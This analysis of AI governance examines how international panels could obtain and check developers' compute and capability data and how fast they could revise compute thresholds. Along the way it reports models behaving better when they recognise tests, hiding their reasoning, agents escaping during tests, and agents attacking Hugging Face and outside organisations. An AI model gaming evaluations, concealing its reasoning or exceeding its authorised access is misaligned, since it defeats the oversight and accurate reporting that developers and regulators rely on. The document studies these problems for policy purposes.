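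A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it would elsewhere. But if it behaved better whenever it considered it, only about 40 out of 1,000 tests would show how it behaves when it doesn't. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because nearly all of them would have the same flaw.

Kaplan's data raises this problem too. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, the more capable models had lower rates of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test, so some of the apparent improvement might be due to models behaving better when they know they are being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

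Evaluators often detect test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. If a later model mentioned tests in only 50% of cases, a panel would not know whether test awareness had fallen or the model had just written down less of its reasoning.

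### Why developers might be candid

Despite these problems, developers publish a good deal, including facts that embarrass them. OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner to the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues found the company very forthcoming and called its cooperation a strong precedent for future investigations. After its own review, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI laboratories, and gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

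Companies have practical reasons to be candid. False statements can lead to lawsuits from investors or penalties from regulators, and a hidden incident may become public anyway if the victim reports it, as Hugging Face did. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down also has to show them what it is doing. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November, and less than two weeks later Kaplan published Anthropic's, writing that he was responding in kind.

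These reasons probably make outright lies rare, at least about facts that outsiders could later check. But a panel also needs figures it can compare across developers, and voluntary disclosures rarely provide them. OpenAI's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, while Anthropic reported 0.225 for its strongest model. The two companies use different scales, so a panel cannot tell from these numbers which model is more capable. When Anthropic published its curve, some commentators were still calling on Google to release one.

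## Ways for a panel to obtain and check developers' data

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report cannot order a developer to hand over anything, so they have to get capability data from someone with that power, from someone the developer trusts, or from indirect evidence.

### What the European Commission can compel

The European Commission has the strongest powers. A developer whose model reaches 10^25 operations must notify the AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The guidelines, by the European Commission (2025), let developers choose how to estimate training compute, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their method. One method is based on hardware:

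C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H their peak speed in operations a second, and U the share of that peak they achieve. The other is based on the model. For many language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

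The guidelines also specify which compute to count. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Developers include the compute they spend generating private training data, even data they discard. They leave out failed experiments, safety tests and, in distillation, the training of the stronger model. A panel could therefore compare figures across companies, but the figures would understate the total compute used to produce a distilled model.

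Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they release the model. The report contains test results and the company's reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for, among other things, giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. The fine can be up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 92* also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the EU's scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to demand the model's parameters, source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators can also require logging to be switched off, so that the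 developer cannot watch the tests and prepare its next model for them.

The Commission has barely used these powers. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Euronews report. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

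The Act exempts research, so lawyers dispute whether it applies to the companies' agents, which escaped during tests. If the exemption holds, the Commission's powers will be weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), companies can also delay disclosure merely by claiming a trade secret. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this by forbidding constraints that materially impede an evaluation, but no court has yet decided which constraints that covers.

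### Whether regulators may pass the data on

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. It lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Neither the UN panel nor the team behind the Safety Report is a national regulator, so the Commission probably could not lawfully send them raw data.

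The Commission could still publish totals that reveal no company's secrets, and a developer could agree to wider sharing. The Commission might also appoint a member of the UN panel as one of its own evaluators, but that person would not be allowed to share the results with the other 39 members.

California offers a panel less data. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold but does not require developers to report how much compute they used. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

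The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt, would probably count only if the model had deceived its own developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The state may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law mentions no international body. A panel would have to rely on the anonymised summary that the Office must produce each year from January 2027.

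### Government testers

Government institutes can test a model before its public release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026) records that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters for capability thresholds because a model that refuses a question about weapons may still be able to answer it. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test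 AI models*.

Developers provide this data voluntarily. A presidential order in June asked companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but officials cannot block the release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The testing framework that followed in August covers hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so it would not help with a threshold for biological weapons.

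The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions. Secret tests don't provide that evidence, because outsiders have to trust the government instead of the company.

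CAISI does publish some results, including a critical evaluation in September 2025 of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. An institute can presumably publish unfavorable findings about a foreign competitor more easily than about a domestic company that lends it models voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes findings on American models, but it too depends on the access developers allow. A comment on the 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the institute had received only shallow access to that model, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

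Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. For their first joint exercise, three of them tested a Llama model that anyone could download, so they did not have to share secrets. A panel could ask the network to run a similar exercise on closed models. Each institute would run the same test on the models it can access and report only how many passed. The panel would get comparable counts without handling the raw results, though it would have to trust each institute to test its own country's companies strictly.

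### Evaluators who come by invitation

Independent evaluators sometimes see more than a government does. METR read agents' internal messages when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but only because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI could redact the report. Donations fund METR, though developers also give it free use of their models.

The EU's rules for appointing evaluators are a useful standard. The European Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources that an expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Such links do not automatically disqualify an evaluator, which is sensible because few people who can test a frontier model have no links to developers.

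A panel could work with evaluators more easily than with a regulator, since it would only have to agree terms with the evaluator and the developer. It should ask for the right to choose the evaluator and to publish the conclusion even if the developer dislikes it. To keep developers from using payment as leverage, the panel could pay evaluators from a common fund to which developers contribute. These arrangements depend on the developer agreeing to take part.

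### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can estimate a model's compute without anyone's permission. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models, described in its *AI scaling*, and grades its compute estimates by confidence. Estimates with the highest grade may be off by a factor of three in either direction, those with the next grade by a factor of ten, and those with the lowest by a factor of about thirty. By comparison, the EU expects developers' estimates to be within 30% of the true figure.

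Estimates improve greatly when a company publishes a few facts. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The second EU formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek also said that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The chips' peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second for 16-bit numbers. If they ran at a third of that speed, which is plausible, the first formula gives the same total. Each method is thus a check on the other, though both rely on DeepSeek's numbers.

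American developers publish fewer such facts, and their training compute has become harder to measure. The first stage, pretraining, made up 90% to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*. Developers now use much more compute for later training and for generating data, which outsiders cannot easily see.

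These gaps also affect estimates of algorithmic efficiency. One participant in a discussion of the forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* noted that such studies leave out closed models that lack good compute estimates, and expected this to make the measured rate of progress too low.

Public benchmarks are a better source of data on capability than on compute. In November, Epoch adopted a new statistical method that gives its capabilities index better-justified margins of error, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But a panel cannot simply add a company's internal scores to this index. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the online note *Epoch AI*.

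### Protection for staff who disclose

An employee can tell an authority which document to ask for. California prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

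The protection covers only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to an evaluator such as METR or an international panel. A safety researcher who took a concern to the UN panel might lose this protection, although other laws might apply.

The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A panel cannot protect anyone from dismissal, so it should direct developers' staff to authorities such as the AI Office rather than collect reports itself. It should treat a report as a reason to request records, not as evidence for a figure, because one employee may have seen only part of a project.

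### How the OPCW keeps secrets

Chemical companies had similar worries about inspectors learning their processes, which the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses in its Confidentiality Annex. A state can designate the information it supplies as confidential, and the OPCW then classifies it as restricted, protected or highly protected. Staff see only what their work requires, and they sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. The OPCW may publish general information if its member states have agreed, and more specific information if the state concerned consents.

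If a state accuses the OPCW of a leak, the two can take the dispute to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people nominated by member states. The Director-General can discipline staff and waive their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable secret might get no compensation. An AI developer whose training methods are worth billions would probably want better terms.

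The Convention gives the Scientific Advisory Board no right to see declarations. Its members are outside experts, so under the need-to-know rule they could presumably see protected data only if the Director-General decided a task required it. The OPCW's secrecy rules therefore mainly serve its inspectors, and an AI panel would have to extend them to some of its scientists.

### A cleared group within the panel

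An AI panel could appoint perhaps six specialists to read raw test results and compute records. They would work in a secure room on a regulator's premises and take no copies. EU law already has a similar arrangement for developers facing fines, who can send named outside lawyers and technical experts to read the Commission's unredacted files, in some cases only on the Commission's premises. These lawyers and experts may not tell the developer what they read. For up to three years after the investigation ends, they must report joining the developer or a competitor.

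The full panel would see only totals, but totals can reveal individual companies' figures when there are few developers. Suppose the group reports that three companies' newest models took 8 × 10^25 operations on average. A company that used 6 × 10^25 can work out that its two rivals used 18 × 10^25 between them. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. It is safer to report how many models fall within wide bands, such as "five of nine models took less than 10^26".

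In its published proposal, the panel should state what kind of information it withheld, why, and whether that information could change the result. California's law is a partial model because it requires a developer that redacts a safety document to describe and justify the redaction and to keep the full text for five years. Panel members outside the cleared group would still have to vote on figures they could not check, so two cleared members should work out each important figure separately.

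### Three figures for one model

Suppose a cleared group investigates a model with a dangerous ability, and the threshold is 10^26 operations. The group has three estimates of the model's training compute.

| Source | Basis | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its declaration, accurate to within 30% | 7 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^25 to 9.1 × 10^25 |
| Cloud provider | 60 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed (range 30% to 45%) | 8.6 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^25 |
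| Outside estimator | 50,000 chips for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, within a factor of 3 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^26 |

The average is about 1.05 × 10^26, just above the threshold. Publishing this average would be a mistake, because the group can find out why the sources disagree. The outside estimator assumed 108 million chip-hours, while the cloud provider recorded 60 million. With the recorded hours, the outside estimate falls to 8.6 × 10^25.

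The cloud provider's range also assumes 16-bit numbers. If the developer used 8-bit numbers, the range would double to 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.9 × 10^26, entirely above the threshold. Billing records don't show which format the developer used, so the group has to look at the training code. Suppose it finds 16-bit numbers and no sign that the developer used chips elsewhere.

The panel could then report a range of 4.9 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^25, which covers both the developer's and the cloud provider's figures. It should also publish the outside estimate and explain why it set that estimate aside. The whole range is below the 10^26 threshold, which justifies lowering the threshold if lawmakers want it to cover models like this one. A threshold of 4.5 × 10^25 would apply to the model anywhere in that range, but one of 8 × 10^25 might miss it.

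A range that extends to both sides of the threshold can also justify a change. Let p be the probability that the current threshold misses the model, and suppose that a lower one would certainly catch it but also cover 3 more harmless models. With M and F again the costs of a miss and a false alarm, lowering the threshold is better if

p × M > 3F.

If the panel is certain of the miss, a government should lower the threshold when M is more than 3F. If the probability of the miss, p, is 60%, M has to be more than 5F. The panel should therefore publish p along with the range, so that governments that worry more about misses can act on weaker evidence.

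A more precise estimate is not always worth waiting for. The range in this example spans a factor of 2. At the central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability halves in less than five months, so a panel that spent six months narrowing the range would lose more accuracy than it gained.

### Objections to sharing the data

A panel that revises a compute threshold needs only one compute figure for each model and enough records to check it. The cleared group can read those records where they already are, so nobody has to gather developers' model parameters or training recipes in one place, which would attract spies. Article 78 likewise limits authorities to strictly necessary data and makes them delete it when they no longer need it. Some risk remains, because rivals could combine even a single compute figure with public benchmark scores to learn how efficient a developer's methods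 are.

Governments may also protect their own companies, as states kept their knowledge of novichoks to themselves. The European Commission's powers reduce this problem because they cover American developers that sell models in Europe, but a developer can still keep its strongest model off the European market. If only a national institute can test a model, the panel could ask a foreign institute to repeat a sample of the tests if the home government agreed.

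A panel could check compute figures with a fairly small staff. If two specialists spent a week on each of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, the work would take 214 person-weeks, or about five full-time staff for a year, and many of the models would be too far from any threshold to need a check. Tests of dangerous abilities require far more resources, so a panel would have to rely on institutes and evaluators for those.

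Developers in countries that do not cooperate are the hardest to check. If they release their models openly, as DeepSeek does, anyone can test the models and count their parameters. If they keep their models secret, a panel can use chip shipments to estimate how much computation is possible, but not to determine who trained which model. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per H100, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 35 hours.

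A panel should therefore state which developers its counts leave out, and not treat missing models as harmless. These omissions matter more for estimating how fast thresholds become outdated than for deciding which companies a threshold covers. A rule would not bind a developer beyond its reach anyway, but a secret laboratory may have found a cheaper way to train a dangerous model, and others will soon discover the same method.

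## One threshold revision put to each of the four bodies

The usual reason to revise a compute threshold is that someone has found a way to train a dangerous model with less compute. Suppose an agreement controls every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and developers must pass an outside audit before releasing one. The parties chose that threshold to catch models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Then a developer trains a model with only 2 × 10^24 operations, and an independent evaluator finds that it has this ability.

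The threshold is now five times too high. Assuming it was exactly right when the parties signed, they signed about 11 months ago if required compute falls sixfold a year, or about 18 months ago if it falls threefold.

*How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in four published proposals, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid this model's training run, because its ban starts at 10^24 operations. Al Ramiah's ban starts at 10^25, which is also where Miotti and Aguirre begin to regulate training. Miotti and Aguirre also limit speed. Miotti would regulate clusters faster than 10^17 operations a second, about a hundred H100 chips, and a cluster at that limit would need some 230 days for the run. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, so the developer could finish in 23 days without exceeding it. A limit on speed can therefore cover a model that falls below the limit on total computation,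 but only if the developer trains it quickly.

### Delay against decay

The table applies the decay formula to how long the four bodies have really taken. Only the last row ends in a binding change.

| Real case | What it ended in | Duration | Fall in required compute at threefold a year | Fall at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's first brief | Publication | 2 months | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
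| Safety Report's first Key Update, after the full report | Publication | 8 months | 2-fold | 3-fold |
| IPCC's 1.5°C report, from the invitation | Publication | 34 months | 22-fold | 160-fold |
| IPCC full cycle | Publication | About 7 years | 2,200-fold | 280,000-fold |
| OPCW novichok change, from formal proposal | Adoption | 13 months | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| The same change | Entry into force | 20 months | 6-fold | 20-fold |

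Suppose a state proposes a threshold of 1.5 × 10^24, just low enough to cover the new model, and the change takes as long as the novichok one. By the time it enters into force, a developer can get the same ability with 10^23 operations at the sixfold rate, or 3.2 × 10^23 at the threefold rate. The proposer would have to set the threshold at that lower figure from the start, and so cover many harmless models of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that developers, by contrast, can use a better training algorithm in their next run.

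The parties to the invented agreement have to adopt any change, but of the four bodies, only the OPCW has a procedure for this. This comparison assumes that the agreement uses the OPCW's procedure for all four. The procedure takes 360 days if no state objects.

### An OPCW for AI

Someone other than a government may be the first to notice a danger. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose agents had attacked it. In the case considered here, the evaluator could write to the agreement's Director-General, who could ask a scientific board for advice. The board would probably take about two months, as the OPCW's did over novichoks. It would rely on published research and whatever information governments volunteered, so it might well confirm the dangerous ability without learning how much compute the developer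 had used.

The board could publish a recommendation to lower the threshold, but a state would then have to propose the text. This step was slow in 2018. Kelle records that Guatemala raised changing the schedules a month after the Salisbury attack, but no state submitted a proposal for another six months. The change first became binding 27 months after the attack. At the sixfold annual rate, required compute falls nearly 60-fold in that time.

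A state's proposal could be based on better data than the board's advice is. Under the procedure in the Convention's *Article XV* (FAS copy), any state may add information for the evaluation. If the developer's home government wanted a lower threshold, it could supply the training records.

The smallest change would be to let the board submit a text itself. In 2018 that would have saved at most three and a half months, the time between the Board's advice and the first proposal. With that right, the board could get a new threshold into force 14 months after the evaluator's letter, or 22 months if one state objected and the dispute took as long as the one over novichoks.

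Even this would be a major reform for the real OPCW, because it would mean amending the Convention. A sympathetic state could get much the same result without that amendment by promising to submit whatever text the Board recommends.

### The IPCC route

An IPCC for AI would start work when governments asked for a report. The report could cite the evaluator's published findings but not the developer's confidential compute figure, because reviewers must be able to see any unpublished source it cites. It could give a range of thresholds with probabilities, and the parties would then decide whether to act, with no deadline.

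If the report took 34 months, it would be out of date when it was published. At the sixfold rate, the ability would by then require about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of what the developer in this case used.

To let this body propose a revision, governments would need to exempt one number from the ban on prescribing policy, and the agreement would have to allow proposals from it. The revision could take effect no sooner than 46 months after the request, since delegates would still approve the summary line by line. It would help more, though it would be a larger change, if governments approved just once a method for calculating the threshold and let the authors repeat the calculation whenever new data arrived. The first round would still take years, but later ones might take weeks.

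### The UN panel's route

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chooses the subjects of its briefs, so it could take up the matter without a government raising it. The General Assembly also allows the panel to consult outside experts informally, so its members could ask the evaluator how hard the testers had tried to draw out the ability, but they could not demand the developer's records. In its September brief, the panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That is a good argument for an international body, but one without access to records would not see enough incidents either.

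The panel could publish in about two months. Its next brief, on a non-emergency subject, was out by 20 November, 60 days after the first, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. But a brief would not start any procedure, and one of the parties would have to turn the panel's findings into a proposal. The UN regional information centre's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* describes the panel as "not a regulatory body".

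The smallest change would require an Assembly resolution allowing the panel to send a figure to the agreement's parties and a clause in the agreement obliging the parties to consider it. A new threshold could then apply after 14 months, as with the OPCW-style board.

An earlier design for the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested that working groups could approve and release urgent reports as preliminary drafts, then release final versions after consulting a committee of experts. A separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, to give it political legitimacy. If governments could footnote a proposed threshold this way, they could record an objection without delaying the proposal.

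### The Safety Report's route

Bengio, as chair, could take up the case on the day the evaluator published. His writers would have the same public research as the UN panel, plus comments from developers who review drafts, possibly including the one that trained the model. A Key Update might follow in six weeks or eight months, judging by the two so far. It would contain evidence about the ability but no recommended threshold. The second Key Update states that its government-nominated advisers gave only technical feedback and that it endorses no particular policy.

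The chair and the advisers could probably change that rule themselves, which makes this the easiest of the four mandates to alter. The agreement would still have to name the report as a proposer. A new threshold could then take effect after 13 to 20 months. Governments might object, though. According to Bengio and colleagues, the experts behind the 2026 edition collectively had full discretion over its content, so a state could not stop them from submitting a threshold it disliked.

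| | OPCW Board | IPCC | UN panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise the Director-General on science | Assess climate research without prescribing policy | Summarise research on non-military AI without prescribing policy | Summarise research on advanced AI without recommending policy |
| Right to propose | None; states propose | None | None | None |
| Government role | Nominate members, decide on changes | Commission reports, approve summaries line by line | Appoint members, no approval of findings | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
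| Access to data | Open literature and what states volunteer | Published research; other sources if reviewers can see them | Published research, company disclosures, informal consultation | Published research and developers' comments |
| Time to publish | About 2 months for the novichok advice | Nearly 3 years for an invited special report | 2 months for a brief | 6 weeks to 8 months for a Key Update |
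| Path to adoption | No-objection procedure, then the Conference if a state objects | Treaty parties decide whether to use the findings | None | None |
| Earliest binding change in the invented case, with a right to propose and no objection | 14 months | 46 months | 14 months | 13 to 20 months |

All the bodies except the IPCC finish at about the same time, because the parties' procedure takes 12 of the 14 months. Shortening that procedure could save most of a year, while replacing one fast panel with another saves a few weeks.

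### Watching the models below the threshold

None of the four bodies would know the model's training compute for certain. Scher and colleagues would deal with this by monitoring training runs that use 10^22 to 10^24 operations, the range below their ban. Before such a run starts, the developer's government must give the technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. The body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Monitoring these runs is also meant to keep the body roughly up to date with algorithmic progress.

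If the invented agreement had a similar band from 10^23 to 10^25, its staff would have known about the 2 × 10^24 run before it began. They could have tested the model before release and used the developer's records to propose a threshold.

The band goes out of date too. At the sixfold rate, the computation needed for the ability falls from 2 × 10^24 to 10^23 operations in 20 months, so the ability would leave the band at about the time a contested, OPCW-style change took effect. At the threefold rate, it would stay in the band for 33 months. The parties therefore have to lower both ends of the band whenever they lower the threshold.

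### A proposal built on a wrong figure

A panel with a standing right to propose doesn't have to wait for a sponsor, but it can also act quickly on bad data. Suppose there is no monitored band and the panel relies on an outside estimate of 8 × 10^24 for a model, four times the true figure. The panel proposes a threshold of 7 × 10^24 to leave a margin, and no state objects. A year later, the new threshold fails to cover the model that prompted it. Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models was also off by about a factor of four.

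Using the low end of the estimate would not have been enough. Epoch AI's highest-graded estimates may be wrong by a factor of three, which puts the low end here at 2.7 × 10^24. Under the OPCW's procedure, a corrected figure would presumably count as a new proposal and take another 360 days.

The panel could instead propose a threshold low enough to remain adequate despite a large error, say 10^24, and offer to raise it if developers open their records. That would put the burden of secrecy on the companies that can end it. It would also be hard on small developers who have nothing to hide but cannot easily document old training runs. The agreement should at least let the panel correct a factual error within the original deadline.

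### How many states it takes to stop a change

Under the OPCW's rule, a single objection sends a proposal to the next session of the Conference, which normally meets once a year. In the hypothetical case, the developer's home government is most likely to object, and it could delay the decision by nearly a year if it did so soon after a session.

The agreement could require more objections to block a change. If it had 60 parties and a change took effect unless 20 objected, the home government would need 19 allies to block it. The parties could also shorten each step: 15 days for the technical evaluation, 30 for the council's recommendation, 30 for objections and 30 for developers to prepare. The process would then take 105 days, compared with 360 under the OPCW's rule. At the sixfold rate, required compute would fall by about 40% in 105 days, compared with more than 80% in 360.

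But a government that has lost such a count can still refuse to apply the new threshold to the developer in its territory. A veto for the leading powers, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, makes compliance more likely once a change passes, but a home government with a veto could block the change alone. Weighting objections by computing power would have much the same effect, because so much of it is in the United States. A high bar for objections works best for small corrections, where a government loses less by complying than by breaking the agreement.

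### Temporary limits

The emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. Under the OPCW's procedure, such a change would protect the public for one month, then leave an eleven-month gap before the permanent change. Even under the 105-day procedure, the gap would be 75 days. A temporary limit has to last until the parties decide, but it also needs a final date, or a majority that likes it could keep it in force by never holding the vote.

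A mistaken temporary limit does the most harm if the rule is a ban. The developer of a harmless model at 3 × 10^24 could probably tolerate an unnecessary audit, but a ban would leave thousands of expensive chips idle in the middle of a training run. Emergency powers are therefore easier to justify for audits and reporting than for bans.

A lower threshold, temporary or permanent, also cannot recall the model that caused the alarm if its developer has already published the parameters. Scher and colleagues concede that stopping people from using such models is not feasible. Their draft instead bans further training above 10^23 operations on models that existed before the agreement, to prevent large modifications.

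### Scheduled reviews and pressure to raise the threshold

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) accepts that rules may need conservative thresholds where precise targeting is impossible, and recommends reassessing them periodically. How conservative they must be depends on the time between reviews. To stay low enough for a whole year at the sixfold rate, the new threshold would have to start at a sixth of 2 × 10^24, or 3.3 × 10^23. With reviews every three months, it could start at 1.3 × 10^24, which would exempt developers whose harmless models fall between those two figures. Allowing for the time needed to adopt the threshold would lower both figures.

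Every review also gives developers a chance to ask for a higher threshold. A company with a harmless model at 1.5 × 10^25 might, with its government's support, ask the parties to raise the threshold to 3 × 10^25. The request could be made in good faith. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would loosen its limits on chip clusters if oversight proved very effective or if particular abilities turned out to be less dangerous. But the company's evidence concerns one harmless model and does not explain the dangerous one at 2 × 10^24.

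The parties could make the threshold harder to raise than to lower. A reduction would take effect unless a third of them objected, while an increase would need two thirds in favour and a panel finding that the danger had fallen. Over several years, this rule would tend to lower the threshold even when nobody gained from it. Governments whose companies paid for pointless audits might leave the agreement. The panel should therefore count the harmless models above the threshold at each review as carefully as the dangerous ones below it.

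### Thresholds that move by formula

The parties could avoid repeated votes by writing the decay formula into the agreement, so that the threshold after t years is 10^25 / g^t. Nobody would have to propose each reduction and no state could object to a particular one, but every later threshold would depend on the value chosen for g.

If the parties chose a rate of 3 and the true rate was 6, the threshold would have fallen only to 3.7 × 10^24 when the dangerous model appeared after 11 months, and the agreement would not cover it. If they chose 6 and the true rate was 3, the model would appear after 18 months, when the threshold was already down to about 7 × 10^23. The agreement would then cover it, along with many harmless models. Neither version would work if training methods suddenly improved.

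It might be better for the panel to re-estimate g every three months and for the threshold to change automatically with the estimate. The panel would then in effect adopt changes, and an error in its compute figures would become law without a vote. To limit the damage, the parties could let the automatic rule halve the threshold at most once a quarter and require a vote for anything faster. Four halvings a year would lower the threshold by a factor of 16, enough for the central estimate of 6 and for the estimate of 9 based on the best methods. At 60, the highest published estimate, the threshold would fall too slowly unless the parties voted for faster cuts. Developers would also need to know which threshold applied to a training run that lasted several months, so the agreement could apply the one in force on the day training began.

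All these rules eventually lower the threshold to a level the parties cannot monitor. Scher and colleagues leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and a 16-chip cluster can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The computation needed for the ability in the invented case would fall to that level in three years at the sixfold rate, and in just under five at the threefold rate. The parties could keep lowering the threshold after that, but they could no longer see who was crossing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise considers it probably unworkable to prevent violations indefinitely. It suggests that governments needing more time to prepare defences could restrict the manufacture and purchase of AI hardware, and perhaps the most compute-intensive experiments with new algorithms, though at a high cost.
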